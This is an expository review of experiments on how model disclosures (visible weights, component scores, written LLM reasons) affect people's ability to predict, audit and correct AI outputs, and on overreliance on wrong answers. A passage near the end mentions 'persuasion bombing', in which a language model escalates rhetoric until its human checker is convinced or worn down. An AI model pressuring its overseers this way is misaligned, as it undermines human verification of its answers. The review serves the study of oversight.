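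People who had seen the linear model's weights predicted its verdict correctly 54.5% of the time, compared with 53.1% for people who had not. Neither group did much better than guessing. But the highlights showing the weights always appeared after the guess, so the experiment tested what people had learned from the word weights in 20 reviews, which is a harder test than reading a table. In the apartment-price experiments, where people could see the weights while predicting, they did better with a small model.

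The weights were much more useful for editing. During training, people who could see them reversed 37% of the model's verdicts, compared with 8% for people who could not. Most of this advantage disappeared in the tests, when the highlights were removed. The group that had seen the weights reversed 16% of verdicts and the other group reversed 15%. The first group also lowered the model's confidence by about three points more, but this difference was barely statistically significant.

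Arora and colleagues also tried to explain BERT, a neural network that reads text. They trained a linear model to imitate it. During the participants' training, they showed one group the 20 words that counted most towards each verdict in the imitation, along with highlights. In the tests, this group's edits reversed 32% of BERT's verdicts, compared with 12% for people without an explanation, but the group was no better at predicting the verdicts (56% against 57%). Arora and colleagues had suspected that people might learn a few links between words and verdicts without grasping how all the words combine. A person who knows that one word suggests a fake review can use that to improve an edit, but has to weigh the word against all the others to predict the verdict.

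### The cognitive window

Disclosing a rule can also leave people worse off. *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning* (Ai, Muggleton and colleagues, 2020) proposes that a machine-learned rule helps people only if it falls within a "cognitive window" with two limits.

One limit concerns learning the rule. Ai and colleagues picture a learner as searching through all the rules that could be built from familiar parts, and they expect harm when there are too many to search. If a program has *n* clauses (separate logical statements), each built from one of *m* templates with at most *j* conditions, and there are *p* basic concepts, the number of possible programs is

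*mⁿ* × *p*^((1 + *j*)*n*)

Their experiment had four templates, two conditions and two basic concepts, so each extra clause multiplied the number of possible programs by 4 × 2³ = 32. Two clauses allow 1,024 programs, four allow about a million, and seven allow about 34 billion.

The other limit is the effort of using the rule. Ai and colleagues add up the symbols a person would have to handle at each step of applying it, and compare the total with the effort of solving the problem from minimal knowledge. They expect no benefit unless using the rule takes clearly less effort.

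They tested this with a disguised version of noughts and crosses, in which players win by occupying all three territories on an island or three territories with the same resource. A program had learned rules for winning in one, two or three moves. The one-move rule is to make the winning move. The other two rules rely on pairs. A player has a pair when they hold two of the three territories needed to win and the third is empty. The two-move rule is to create two pairs, because the opponent can block only one, while leaving the opponent with none. The three-move rule is to create one pair, which forces the opponent to block, and then reach a position where the two-move rule applies. Each rule gives the best move, so playing well means predicting what the program would do.

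Participants chose moves in 15 positions, trained on nine more, and then faced rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During training everyone learned which moves were right, and half also saw the program's rule in words and pictures. The main comparison was between two groups of 29 people recruited online, all with middling scores at the start:

| Rule | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|
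| Win in one move | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Better play than without it |
| Win in three moves | Worse play than before training |

This fits the proposal. The one-move rule saves no effort, because anyone who can recognise a win can find it directly. The two-move rule is short, and counting pairs is easier than imagining every reply. The three-move rule has seven clauses when written out in full. The researchers asked people to describe their strategy for those positions, and nobody gave a complete answer. Ai and colleagues think people learned only part of the rule and played worse as a result.

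The evidence for the exact limits is weak. Ai and colleagues estimated that online participants could take in two clauses and a group of students four. They based these estimates on what the participants wrote about their strategies, then tested the prediction against the same people's scores. The student comparison involved only nine people and was inconclusive. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses found no consistent effect, perhaps because most players already knew the game.

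Participants also had to apply the rules from memory. Auditors can consult a disclosure as they work, so a rule that is too long to memorise should be less of a problem for them. The effort of applying the rule would still matter, because an auditor with access to the model can simply run it on a test case, which takes less effort than applying any written rule.

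## How visible weights and component scores affect error detection

To catch a model's error, an auditor has to compare its answer with the facts of the case. Studying the weights could help with that comparison or distract the auditor from the case.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues ran four apartment-price experiments to test which of these happens. They preregistered all four, recording their hypotheses before they collected data. They first reported the work in 2018 and published the final version in 2021.

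### Pricing apartments with and without the weights

Participants recruited online estimated what apartments on Manhattan's Upper West Side had sold for. They saw eight facts about each apartment: its number of bedrooms, bathrooms, and total rooms, its floor area, maintenance fee, and days on the market, and its distances from the subway and a school. Most also saw price estimates from a model that added up weighted inputs. One version of the model used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, the two facts that best predicted the price, and another used all eight. Half of the people given each version could see its weights, and the other half saw only its estimates.

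The researchers took care that everyone got the same advice. They gave both versions the same starting constant and the same weights for bathrooms and floor area, then fitted the other six weights. For the ordinary apartments, they used only those that both versions priced the same to the nearest 100,000 dollars. Any difference between the groups therefore came from what people saw of the model.

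In the first two experiments, people practised on ten apartments and learned their true prices. For each of twelve more apartments, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate, without learning the true price. The first ten of these twelve apartments were ordinary, and the last two had odd layouts that misled the model.

The two-input version calculated prices in dollars like this:

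price = 350,000 × bathrooms + 1,000 × square feet − 260,000

One of the odd apartments had one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model priced it at 1,050,000 + 726,000 − 260,000 = 1,516,000, which participants saw rounded to 1.5 million. The model gave almost the same price, 1,580,000, to an apartment with two bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,140 square feet. With only one bathroom, the odd apartment's price would have been 816,000.

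The model adds 350,000 for each bathroom, regardless of the number of bedrooms. This weight may suit ordinary apartments, where extra bathrooms usually come with extra bedrooms, but it makes little sense when two extra bathrooms take up space in a small one-bedroom home.

The researchers invented this apartment, so it has no true price, but they were confident that the model overpriced it. The other odd apartment was real. It had one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, and sold for 649,000. The two-input version of the model priced it at 1,190,000.

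### Better prediction, worse correction

The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. These are the averages for the ten ordinary apartments, in thousands of dollars:

| What people saw | Error in guessing the model's price | Gap between their own price and the model's | Error in their own price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two inputs, weights visible | 132 | 155 | 233 |
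| Two inputs, weights hidden | 206 | 144 | 232 |
| Eight inputs, weights visible | 261 | 164 | 248 |
| Eight inputs, weights hidden | 239 | 151 | 234 |
| No model | | | 331 |

People predicted the model's prices best when it had two inputs and they could see the weights. With eight inputs, people who could see the weights predicted slightly worse than people who had only seen examples of the model's prices. The eight-input model had no interactions, so a patient reader could have worked through it one input at a time, but few people may go to that trouble for a dozen apartments and a flat payment of $2.50.

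Some of the eight weights may also have looked wrong. The weight on total rooms was negative because the model already counted bedrooms and bathrooms separately. A reader who looked at that weight alone could easily misunderstand it, as with the vaccination weight in Lipton's flu example.

The researchers expected people to follow the visible two-input model more closely than the hidden eight-input one, but they found no significant difference (people's prices differed from the model's by 155,000 and 151,000). Following either model would have made people more accurate, because the model's prices for these ten apartments were wrong by roughly 170,000 on average, while people who had its help were wrong by more than 230,000. In the first experiment, people who saw the two weights said they were more confident in the model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale, but this did not change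 how closely they followed it. The difference in confidence was not significant in the second experiment.

For the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see the weights stayed closer to the model's inflated price. Average estimates were 1.48 and 1.38 million in the two groups that saw the weights, and 1.36 and 1.25 million in the two that did not. The researchers had expected the opposite, although they had not committed to a direction in advance.

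Accuracy results were similar for the odd apartment that was real. People with no model came closest to its true price, and among those who had a model, the ones who could see its weights made larger errors. The gap between people's estimates and the model's price did not differ significantly between the groups, but that measure is less informative because it doesn't distinguish people who went even higher than the model from people who corrected its price downwards.

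A second experiment with 750 new people divided the prices by ten, in case New York prices had confused participants from elsewhere. The main results were the same. People predicted the outputs of the visible two-input model best, followed it no more closely than the hidden eight-input one, and corrected the price of the three-bathroom apartment less when they could see the weights.

In both experiments, people who saw eight weights also did worst on all three measures in the table: they were the worst at predicting the model, strayed furthest from its useful advice, and made the largest errors of anyone who had a model. The researchers noticed this pattern only after they had the data, which makes it weaker evidence than a result they had predicted. The loss in accuracy was also small. In the first experiment, the groups with a model differed by at most about 16,000, or roughly 1% of the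 average selling price.

### Overload or anchoring

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest two reasons why visible weights might have made people worse at correcting the model. Both could have operated at once.

The first explanation is overload, by which they mean a strain on visual attention rather than working memory. A person looking at a screen full of weights and sums may not notice that a one-bedroom apartment has three bathrooms.

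Anchoring is the tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. In the first two experiments, people gave their final price estimate while their guess of the model's price was still on the screen. People who saw the two weights could work out that the model would price the odd apartment high. People without the weights apparently assumed the model would adjust for the strange layout, so they guessed too low. Anchoring on that low guess may have pulled down their final estimates and so helped them correct the model's error.

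In a third experiment, a thousand new people priced all twelve apartments before they heard about any model. They then went through the apartments again, saw the model's prices, and revised their estimates with their first answers in view. People who could see the weights corrected for the model's errors on the odd apartments as well as people who could not. Both explanations fit this result, because people had already looked at each apartment without distraction and were starting from their own estimates.

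The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model. If *u₁* is a person's first estimate, *u₂* the final one and *m* the model's price, then

weight of advice = |*u₂* − *u₁*| / |*m* − *u₁*|

Someone who starts at 900,000, sees a model price of 1,000,000 and settles on 950,000 has moved halfway to the model's price and scores 0.5. The planned comparison, between the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input one, again found no significant difference. Across both versions, however, people who could see the weights moved further, averaging 0.64 with each version, compared with 0.55 and 0.60 for people who could not. In the first experiment, people who could see the weights had strayed slightly further from the model's prices for ordinary apartments. The evidence on whether seeing the weights makes people follow a model's good advice is therefore mixed.

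The researchers collected every first estimate before mentioning the model because of what happened in an earlier trial. In that trial, people gave a first estimate of an apartment's price, saw the model and its price, revised their estimate, and then moved on to the next apartment. Among people who saw the two-input weights, first estimates for later apartments soon moved closer to the model's prices, probably because they had started to use the weights themselves. This could help someone learning to price apartments, but an auditor who picks up a model's weights this way loses some of the independent judgment needed to check the model.

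The fourth experiment tried to separate the two explanations. Its 800 participants used only the two-input model and never had to guess its prices, so there was no guess for them to anchor on. The researchers added an even stranger apartment, with one bedroom and three bathrooms in 350 square feet. For both odd apartments, half of the participants saw a red message saying that the combination of bedrooms and bathrooms was unusual and asking them to take it into account. Their average estimates, in millions of dollars, were:

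| Apartment and message | Weights visible | Weights hidden | Model's price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 726 square feet, no warning | 1.43 | 1.32 | 1.5 |
| 726 square feet, warning | 1.27 | 1.27 | 1.5 |
| 350 square feet, no warning | 1.03 | 0.92 | 1.1 |
| 350 square feet, warning | 0.89 | 0.84 | 1.1 |

Without the warning, people who saw the weights stayed closer to the inflated prices, as before, so anchoring on a guess about the model cannot be the whole cause. With the warning, the difference vanished for the larger apartment. For the smaller one it shrank to 50,000, and this remaining difference could be due to chance.

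This is consistent with overload, but the earlier experiments are harder to reconcile with it. In those experiments, the number of inputs had no strong effect on how well people corrected the odd prices, which is why the researchers used only the two-input model in the fourth. If overload were the cause, eight weights should have distracted people more than two, because they fill more of the screen.

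The warning also asked people to act on the layout, as well as pointing it out. Some participants may have already noticed the three bathrooms and assumed that the model was right. Others may have thought the weights justified the price, since they could see that three bathrooms at 350,000 each came to more than a million. The researchers could not rule out these possibilities because they did not record what people looked at or how they reasoned.

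The right remedy depends on why people miss the model's errors. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest training a second model to flag unusual cases, and hiding the weights until someone asks to see them. If people were overlooking odd inputs, either might work, though a flag would miss errors on cases that look normal. For example, one of the ordinary test apartments had three bedrooms, two bathrooms and 1,530 square feet, and the two-input model priced it $560,000 too low. That error was slightly larger than the one it made on the real apartment with the odd layout.

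### How far the apartment results apply to auditors

The participants were lay people doing a short online task, and the experiments used one kind of model, one market and very few unusual apartments. Some people may have distrusted the two-input model because it ignored six of the eight facts they could see, even though using all eight barely improved accuracy.

Experts can misuse information about a model too. In *Interpreting Interpretability*, Kaur, Nori and colleagues studied data scientists who used two tools for explaining models. According to Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, the study found that the data scientists trusted the tools too much and misused them. Technical training alone may therefore not prevent excessive trust or misuse.

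A more important difference is that participants were asked to price apartments, not to evaluate the model. An auditor might examine the bathroom weight and ask when it would produce bad prices, as the researchers themselves did. The weights helped them see that the model overvalued additional bathrooms, and they designed the odd apartments to exploit this. Participants who saw the same weights were worse at correcting the model's prices.

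### The same model as points or as rules

The apartment experiments compared a visible model with a hidden one. In *On Interpretability and Overreliance*, Skirzynski, Glassman and Ustun (2024) made a similar comparison, but accounted for people's prior beliefs and calculated how much reliance would have been rational. They found that models people can inspect may lead to overreliance, and that the amount varies between models that researchers would consider equally easy to interpret. They concluded that transparency is currently counterproductive for promoting appropriate reliance. The apartment experiments don't support so strong a conclusion, because visible weights did no detectable harm when people had priced the apartments first.

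The form of a disclosure may explain some of this variation. Skirzynski, Ustun and Glassman, in *What do we even know about interpretability?*, presented the same model in two logically equivalent forms, as a score and as a list of sets of conditions, where meeting any one set was enough for a positive answer.

A lender could present a simple policy as a score or as a set of rules. Suppose it approves applicants who meet at least two of three conditions: old accounts, low debt and no late payments. In the score version, applicants earn one point for each condition they meet, and the lender approves anyone with two or more points. In the rules version, the lender approves anyone with old accounts and low debt, old accounts and no late payments, or low debt and no late payments. Both versions are complete disclosures of the same policy.

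Skirzynski and colleagues found that people relied on the score more than on the rules and made more costly errors with it. When the researchers made the score look more complicated by using fractional weights, people behaved much as they did with the rules. In the lender's case, this would be like awarding 0.7 points per condition and requiring 1.4, which would not change who gets a loan.

This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that people miss errors because a disclosure gives them too much to look at, since people relied too much on the version that looked simplest. They may trust a tidy table of points because it is easy to read, and be more careful with untidy numbers. The result also complicates the choice of format, because decimals probably contributed to the mistakes people made when Slack and colleagues asked them to calculate outputs by hand. A format that helps people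 predict a model's outputs might also make them too willing to accept those outputs.

### Showing the assessments behind a combined answer

A disclosure can also include results from partway through a decision. In the loan example, the points an applicant gains or loses on each line are component scores, which show an auditor where the total came from. When a model combines different kinds of evidence, such as photographs and written records, its developer could likewise disclose the model's result for each kind.

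The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues tested this. Participants had some experience of buying or evaluating used cars but did not work in the trade. Each judged the asking prices in 16 German listings, and three independent car experts supplied the correct answers. Everyone saw the AI's overall verdict, and half also saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on specifications such as mileage and age. The researchers also varied whether the AI gave written reasons.

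The AI, OpenAI's language model GPT-5.1, judged each listing three times, once from the photographs, once from the specifications and once from both together. It knew the asking price each time. The model therefore did not calculate its overall verdict from the two separate assessments. When those assessments conflicted, no display explained why the overall verdict agreed with one rather than the other. A complete disclosure would have to explain this, so the experiment tests only a partial disclosure.

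The researchers expected the separate assessments to be most useful when they conflicted, because a conflict could warn people to take a closer look. They chose the listings so that the overall verdict was right 75% of the time whether the assessments agreed or not. Agreement therefore gave participants no information about whether the verdict was correct. Averaged over people with and without written reasons, the results were:

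| | Overall verdict only | Separate assessments also visible |
|---|---|---|
| **Assessments agreed** | | |
| Right verdicts followed | 70.8% | 80.0% |
| Wrong verdicts overridden | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| **Assessments disagreed** | | |
| Right verdicts followed | 68.8% | 69.4% |
| Wrong verdicts overridden | 46.2% | 46.7% |

When people could see that the two assessments agreed, they followed the overall verdict more often, whether it was right or wrong, and overrode only a quarter of the wrong ones. Seeing that the assessments disagreed barely changed what they did.

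Visible agreement still made people more accurate overall, by 3.8 percentage points, because most verdicts were right. But the gap between how often they followed right and wrong verdicts narrowed from about 8 points to 5. Across all the listings, showing the separate assessments raised accuracy by 2.2 points, which was not statistically significant in the researchers' main preregistered test. The finding about agreement comes from a further analysis of how often people followed the advice, where the effect was much too large to attribute to chance.

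Participants had some reason to find agreement convincing. Suppose two independent assessors each get 75% of yes-or-no questions right. Both are right 0.75 × 0.75 = 56.25% of the time, and both are wrong 0.25 × 0.25 = 6.25% of the time. When they agree, they are right in 56.25 / (56.25 + 6.25) = 90% of cases. If they always make the same mistakes, their agreement adds no information, and they are right 75% of the time.

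One language model produced the car assessments, and it could make the same mistake about a car from the photographs as from the specifications. People tend to overlook this kind of dependence. Mishra and colleagues cite *The Illusion of Consensus* by Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in which people treated agreement between dependent sources as independent confirmation even after learning that only independent support should count.

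The experiment does not show that people are wrong to trust agreement in general. In many real systems, errors are more likely when sources conflict, but the researchers deliberately removed that link. Participants also never found out which verdicts were right, so they could not learn how well agreement predicted a correct verdict. Even perfectly accurate component scores do not show how often the model has been right when its sources agreed and when they conflicted, but an auditor with records of its past decisions could check this.

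It is less clear why people ignored the disagreements. The screen included no notice that a conflict might be a warning. The photo-based assessment also tended to rate prices as reasonable, so people may not have taken it seriously when it differed from the other assessment. The researchers did not record whether people read the separate assessments, and some may not have.

Conflicting listings may also have been easier to judge. Even when people could not see the conflict, they overrode 46.2% of the wrong verdicts on these listings, compared with 37.5% on the others. But only eight listings of each kind had wrong verdicts, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

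### Several advisers and intermediate concepts

People do react to disagreement in some other settings, though not always usefully. In *Does More Advice Help?* (2024), Lu, Wang and Yin gave people a second opinion alongside an AI's advice. According to Mishra and colleagues' summary, people relied less on the AI when the second opinion disagreed with it, whether the AI was right or wrong. In *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), Tsuchiya and Baba used panels of AI advisers. People relied too much on unanimous panels and hesitated when opinions varied widely, although a single dissenting adviser sometimes led to better decisions.

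People reacted to disagreements between separate advisers but not to the conflicting assessments of used cars, perhaps because separate advisers seem more independent than two assessments from one system. But a general loss of confidence that helps people catch more errors also leads them to reject good advice.

Explaining each side of a disagreement may not solve this. In *Dissenting Explanations*, Reingold, Shen and Talati (2024) studied people who could see that models disagreed. According to Mishra and colleagues, also showing which inputs had influenced each model could increase overreliance.

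Other models reach their answers through named intermediate concepts. A model that classifies birds might first identify wing colour and beak shape, then use them to predict the species. Showing these intermediate predictions gives an auditor specific claims to check against the image, which seems more useful than a weight or an overall verdict.

The evidence for this is mixed. According to Mishra and colleagues, Furby, Cunnington and colleagues found in *The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) that seeing such concepts made people agree with a model more often but didn't make them more accurate. People's agreement reflected the model's performance only when they could change the concepts. Buçinca and colleagues showed some participants ingredient lists, which are also intermediate concepts, and showed others similar plates of food. Those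 who saw the ingredient lists corrected fewer of the AI's mistakes.

The value of detail may also depend on the auditor's experience. In *Human–Computer Collaboration for Skin Cancer Recognition*, Tschandl, Rinner and colleagues (2020) varied how much detail an AI gave about medical images, and the more detailed outputs helped the least experienced people most. Novices may learn from the detail what to look for, which specialists already know. If the same holds for audits, component scores would be least useful to the experts who are most likely to conduct the audits.

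In *Towards Human-AI Deliberation* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2025), participants gave their own opinion on each aspect of a decision, then discussed with the AI any aspects on which they differed. Mishra and colleagues report that this produced more appropriate reliance than a conventional explanation. Because participants had to judge each aspect, they could see exactly where they and the AI disagreed. With the used-car display, participants made only one judgment per car, so they could accept the overall verdict without forming their own view of the photographs or the specifications.

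## Why written reasons increase agreement with wrong answers

Readers have to work out what weights and component scores imply about a case, whereas written reasons tell them. A language model usually answers a question and then gives details that support the answer. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) points out that such details describe why the answer is correct, which is not necessarily why the model gave it.

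Reasons can mislead even when they are accurate. If two applicants have the same record, the invented lender will give the same accurate reasons for approving both, even if one repays and the other defaults.

### From a fluent reason to a wrong answer

Good reasons are evidence for an answer only if they accompany right answers more often than wrong ones. The rule for updating a belief makes this precise:

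odds after reading = odds before reading × (chance of reasons this good if the answer is right ÷ chance if it is wrong)

If an AI is right 73% of the time, the odds that a given answer is right are 73 to 27, or about 2.7. If it writes equally well when it is wrong, good reasons are as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one, and reading them should leave the odds at 2.7. A reader who assumes that good reasons are twice as likely to accompany a right answer as a wrong one will double the odds to 5.4, which is an 84% chance of being right. That reader becomes more confident and accepts more answers, including wrong ones.

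Khanna, Wang and colleagues (2025) argue in *When Medical AI Explanations Help and When They Harm* that people make this mistake with language models. In their model, readers inflate their belief in an answer by a weight of e^(λ*q*), where *q* is the quality of the reasons and λ is how strongly that quality sways the reader. The quality of a person's explanation can be a useful clue because people who are unsure tend to hesitate and hedge, but a language model can write fluently even when its answer is uncertain.

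The researchers tested this on 257 medical students at a Chinese teaching hospital. For each of 15 cases, students divided 100 points among five drugs to show their choice, once before seeing advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o and once after. Half of the students also saw the AI's reasons. For example, the reasons for a patient with a past heart attack compared the patient's cholesterol results with target levels and described what each recommended drug does. The AI was right in 73.4% of cases, while the students had been right 61.7% of the time in an earlier test with similar questions.

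The reasons raised students' accuracy by 6.3 percentage points when the AI was right and lowered it by 4.9 points when it was wrong. Because the AI was right 73.4% of the time, the average effect was a gain of 3.3 points (0.734 × 6.3 − 0.266 × 4.9 = 3.3).

When the AI was wrong, reasons raised the students' certainty from 0.840 to 0.886, on a scale where 1 is complete certainty. Reasons also made students revise their beliefs more. This effect was larger after wrong advice (0.084) than after right advice (0.030), perhaps because students already agreed with much of the right advice. The researchers used these revisions to calculate how accurate students must have thought the AI was. Students who saw reasons treated it as 88.2% accurate when it was right and 79.2% accurate when it was wrong. The reasons accounted for only about 4.3 points of this, so students probably overrated the AI without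 them too.

Showing the AI's uncertainty did not help. Some students saw a single recommendation, while others saw the AI's top two choices with percentages, such as 70% for one drug and 30% for another. When the AI was wrong, adding reasons lowered accuracy by 3.1 points in the first group and 6.6 in the second. Khanna and colleagues suggest that the percentages left students unsure and that the reasons then swayed them towards the wrong drug.

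### When the reader knows something the AI does not

Reasons could also expose an error to a reader who knows enough to see what is wrong with them. Auditors often have information that a model lacks. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people use such information.

The study's 752 online participants played hiring managers and judged 40 candidates. For the first 20, they saw ratings of education and experience. For the other 20, they also saw a rating of personality fit, and the researchers told them that the AI never received it. The right answers came from a formula that gave education a weight of 1, experience 1.2 and personality fit 1.5, so the AI lacked the most important rating. Participants and the AI had to work out the pattern from the same ten past decisions. For each candidate, participants made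 a decision alone, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision, earning 7.5 cents each time they were right.

One group saw only the recommendation, after a message that the AI was thinking. The others also saw a brief or extensive version of the reasoning that Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro produced while working on the problem. The model did not write this text to persuade anyone. Such reasoning often contains doubts and self-checks that could help a reader judge when to trust it.

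| Reasoning shown | Agreement with the AI, fit unknown | Agreement with the AI, fit known | Accuracy gained from knowing fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups overrode the AI more often once they had a rating that the AI lacked. People who saw the AI's reasoning overrode it less than the others did, and they gained less from the rating. The researchers designed the task so that the AI would be more accurate than people without the rating but less accurate than people with it. Extra agreement was therefore reasonable in the first half, before people had the rating, but mostly a mistake in the second.

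The effect was modest, and Chen, Gao and Liang did not report agreement separately for right and wrong recommendations. Accuracy gains could also differ partly because people who saw reasoning did slightly better in the first half of the task and so had less room to improve.

The hiring managers and medical students made their own judgments before they saw the AI's advice, but the written reasons still swayed them. In the apartment experiments, by contrast, visible weights stopped doing harm when people priced the apartments themselves first. Written reasons may be harder to resist than a table of weights, but the tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure.

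### Tone, sources and contradictions

Plainly worded reasons increase agreement with wrong answers about as much as persuasive ones do. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) asked 320 people to predict either whether someone earned more than a certain amount or whether a student would pass a course. All participants saw a table of facts and a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right in roughly 67% to 76% of cases. Some also saw reasons that the model had written in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

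People followed the AI significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none. The result for persuasive reasons was similar but less certain, and the extremely persuasive ones seem to have put some readers off. Accuracy did not differ significantly between the four groups. Much of the increase in agreement came from cases where the AI was wrong, but the researchers had not planned this analysis, so it is weaker evidence than the main result. Participants learned the right answer after every case, so they could have noticed that good reasons sometimes came with bad predictions, but 20 cases may not have been enough.

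Kim and colleagues studied what else in a response affects whether people believe it. They first watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, such as whether Paris has hosted the Summer Olympics more often than Tokyo. These people treated contradictions as a warning and looked for sources they could check. The researchers then gave 308 people difficult factual questions with answers from a fictional AI called Theta. They varied whether the answer was right, whether it came with an explanation, and whether it included links to sources.

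Explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers. Links also increased reliance on right answers, though by less than explanations did, and reduced reliance on wrong ones. People relied less on wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself than when they saw a consistent explanation or none. These contradictions arose naturally in the AI's responses, so those responses may have differed from the others in additional ways.

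Readers who don't know the subject can still catch an error through links to outside evidence or contradictions in the text, but a complete disclosure may contain neither. The loan table applies one rule consistently, so an accurate account of a bad decision will not contradict itself, and it has no such links.

Readers also need something to check the reasons against. *The Narrative AI Advantage?* (2025), by Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, describes a field experiment with MIT Solve, which runs competitions for social-purpose projects. Seventy-two experts and 156 other volunteers screened 48 real proposals on health equity. They worked without AI, with pass-or-fail recommendations from GPT-4, or with recommendations and written reasons. Adding reasons made no significant difference to agreement when the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds, but raised it by 12 percentage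 points when the AI's objection was a matter of judgment.

Lane and colleagues also recorded mouse clicks. When the AI recommended rejecting a proposal on factual grounds, evaluators who clicked more were more likely to override it, especially if they had seen reasons. This fits the idea that reasons do less harm when people investigate them, but people who already disagreed may have clicked more because they were looking for support for their view.

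The extra agreement did not lead to better decisions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025), in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*, analysed 3,002 decisions from the same experiment and found that people screened better with AI recommendations than without them, but that adding reasons brought no further improvement. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, describes a later version of the research in which only the bare recommendations improved decisions. Evaluators who also saw reasons rejected more proposals that an independent expert panel would have advanced. The researchers concluded that the reasons had replaced "independent verification."

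Questioning the AI may not stop people from agreeing with its wrong answers. MIT Sloan quotes Steven Randazzo, who co-wrote research on "persuasion bombing," in which a language model produces increasingly forceful rhetoric in support of its answer until the person checking it is convinced or worn down.

### Whether longer reasons do more harm

In the hiring experiment, one line of reasoning increased people's agreement with the AI, but adding two more had almost no further effect. The extensive version contained three lines of reasoning that all reached the same recommendation, and the brief version contained only the first. When people knew the candidate's personality fit, they agreed with the AI 81.3% of the time after the brief version and 81.7% after the extensive one. Going from no reasoning to the brief version raised agreement by four points.

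Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found in an experiment with 301 people that longer explanations made participants more confident in a language model's answers but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones (described in Koch, 2026, *Beyond the Steeper Curve*). *Adjust for Trust* (2025) summarises earlier research in which people who read long written explanations tended to believe plausible ones without checking their facts or logic.

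These findings are compatible because someone who already agrees with an answer after reading one paragraph of reasons can become surer of it after reading three, without changing their yes-or-no decision. Shortening the reasons might leave people less overconfident, but the hiring experiment gives little reason to expect them to override more wrong answers. That experiment compared only two lengths, and its extra text repeated the same conclusion. Added detail that gave readers something new to check could have a different effect.

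### Lay people and clinicians

Doctors should be better than lay people at recognising a bad medical argument. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested both groups in separate experiments in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026.

In the first, 623 lay people judged whether each of 12 photographs showed a melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer, or a harmless mole. An AI gave the right answer for ten photographs and the wrong answer for two. Everyone saw its prediction and how confident it was. Some people also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced it, a set of similar images, or reasons written by the language model GPT-4V. The table gives the change in accuracy compared with people's judgments without AI, in percentage points:

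| What people saw | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and confidence | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| Heat map added | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| Similar images added | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| Written reasons added | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Compared with showing only the prediction, adding written reasons raised accuracy by 4.8 points when the AI was right and lowered it by 6.5 points when the AI was wrong. If those effects stayed the same, reasons would raise overall accuracy for any AI that was right more than about 58% of the time (6.5 ÷ (4.8 + 6.5)). A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would therefore nearly always include them.

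The reasons tended to overstate ambiguous features in the photograph and rarely described features that were not there. In one case, the AI mistook an unusual but harmless mole for a melanoma, and the reasons cited its mismatched halves. Xu and colleagues suggest that naming a feature can change how people see an image, so that an unclear border begins to look irregular. Zewe reports in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise* that lay people found vague or generic explanations more convincing.

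In the second experiment, 153 primary care physicians named the skin condition in each photograph, a much harder task. Their first diagnosis was right 11.5% of the time without AI, and AI advice raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice made almost no difference to their accuracy, with or without written reasons.

Xu and colleagues take this as a sign that physicians resist bad advice, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose. They were right 11.5% of the time at the start, so they could fall by at most 11.5 points, whereas the lay people started at 69.7%. It is fairer to compare the physicians with 320 medical students who did the same task. The students were more likely than the physicians to be right only when the AI was right, a pattern the researchers counted as deferring to it. This measure is still imperfect, because it also counts people who ignored the AI's wrong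 answer and made a different mistake.

Xu argues in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* that the difference arises because experts can test an explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. With written reasons, the physicians' confidence matched their accuracy better than it had without AI (a correlation of 0.49 against 0.08). But the reasons did not clearly improve their diagnoses. Accuracy rose by 17.7 points with written reasons and by about 8 points more than that with the prediction alone, though the 8-point gap could be due to chance.

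Physicians also deferred to the AI more often when they saw its answer before forming their own. Among those who received written reasons, the share who deferred was 19 points higher. Each combination of explanation and order had only about 19 physicians, so the size of the increase is very uncertain. The result is still relevant to auditors, who usually see the model's decision first.

Other experiments had mixed results on whether expertise makes a difference. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), people judged whether tutors had praised students appropriately. Written reasoning made them reject fewer of the AI's right suggestions and accept more of its wrong ones, and novices accepted wrong suggestions more often than experts did. In the MIT Solve experiment, reasons influenced experts and other evaluators alike, although the researchers counted anyone affiliated with the organisation as an expert,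 including its financial sponsors.

Among the medical students choosing drugs, the written reasons harmed the more able ones most. Able students who were also suitably unsure of themselves gained 3.6 points from the reasons when the AI was right and lost 12.4 when it was wrong. Less able students who were sure of themselves benefited most. Able students would have got more answers right alone, so they had more to lose from wrong advice and less to gain from right advice. Their losses are consistent with the idea that clinical experience protects people, because they did not have a practising doctor's experience to help them resist wrong advice.

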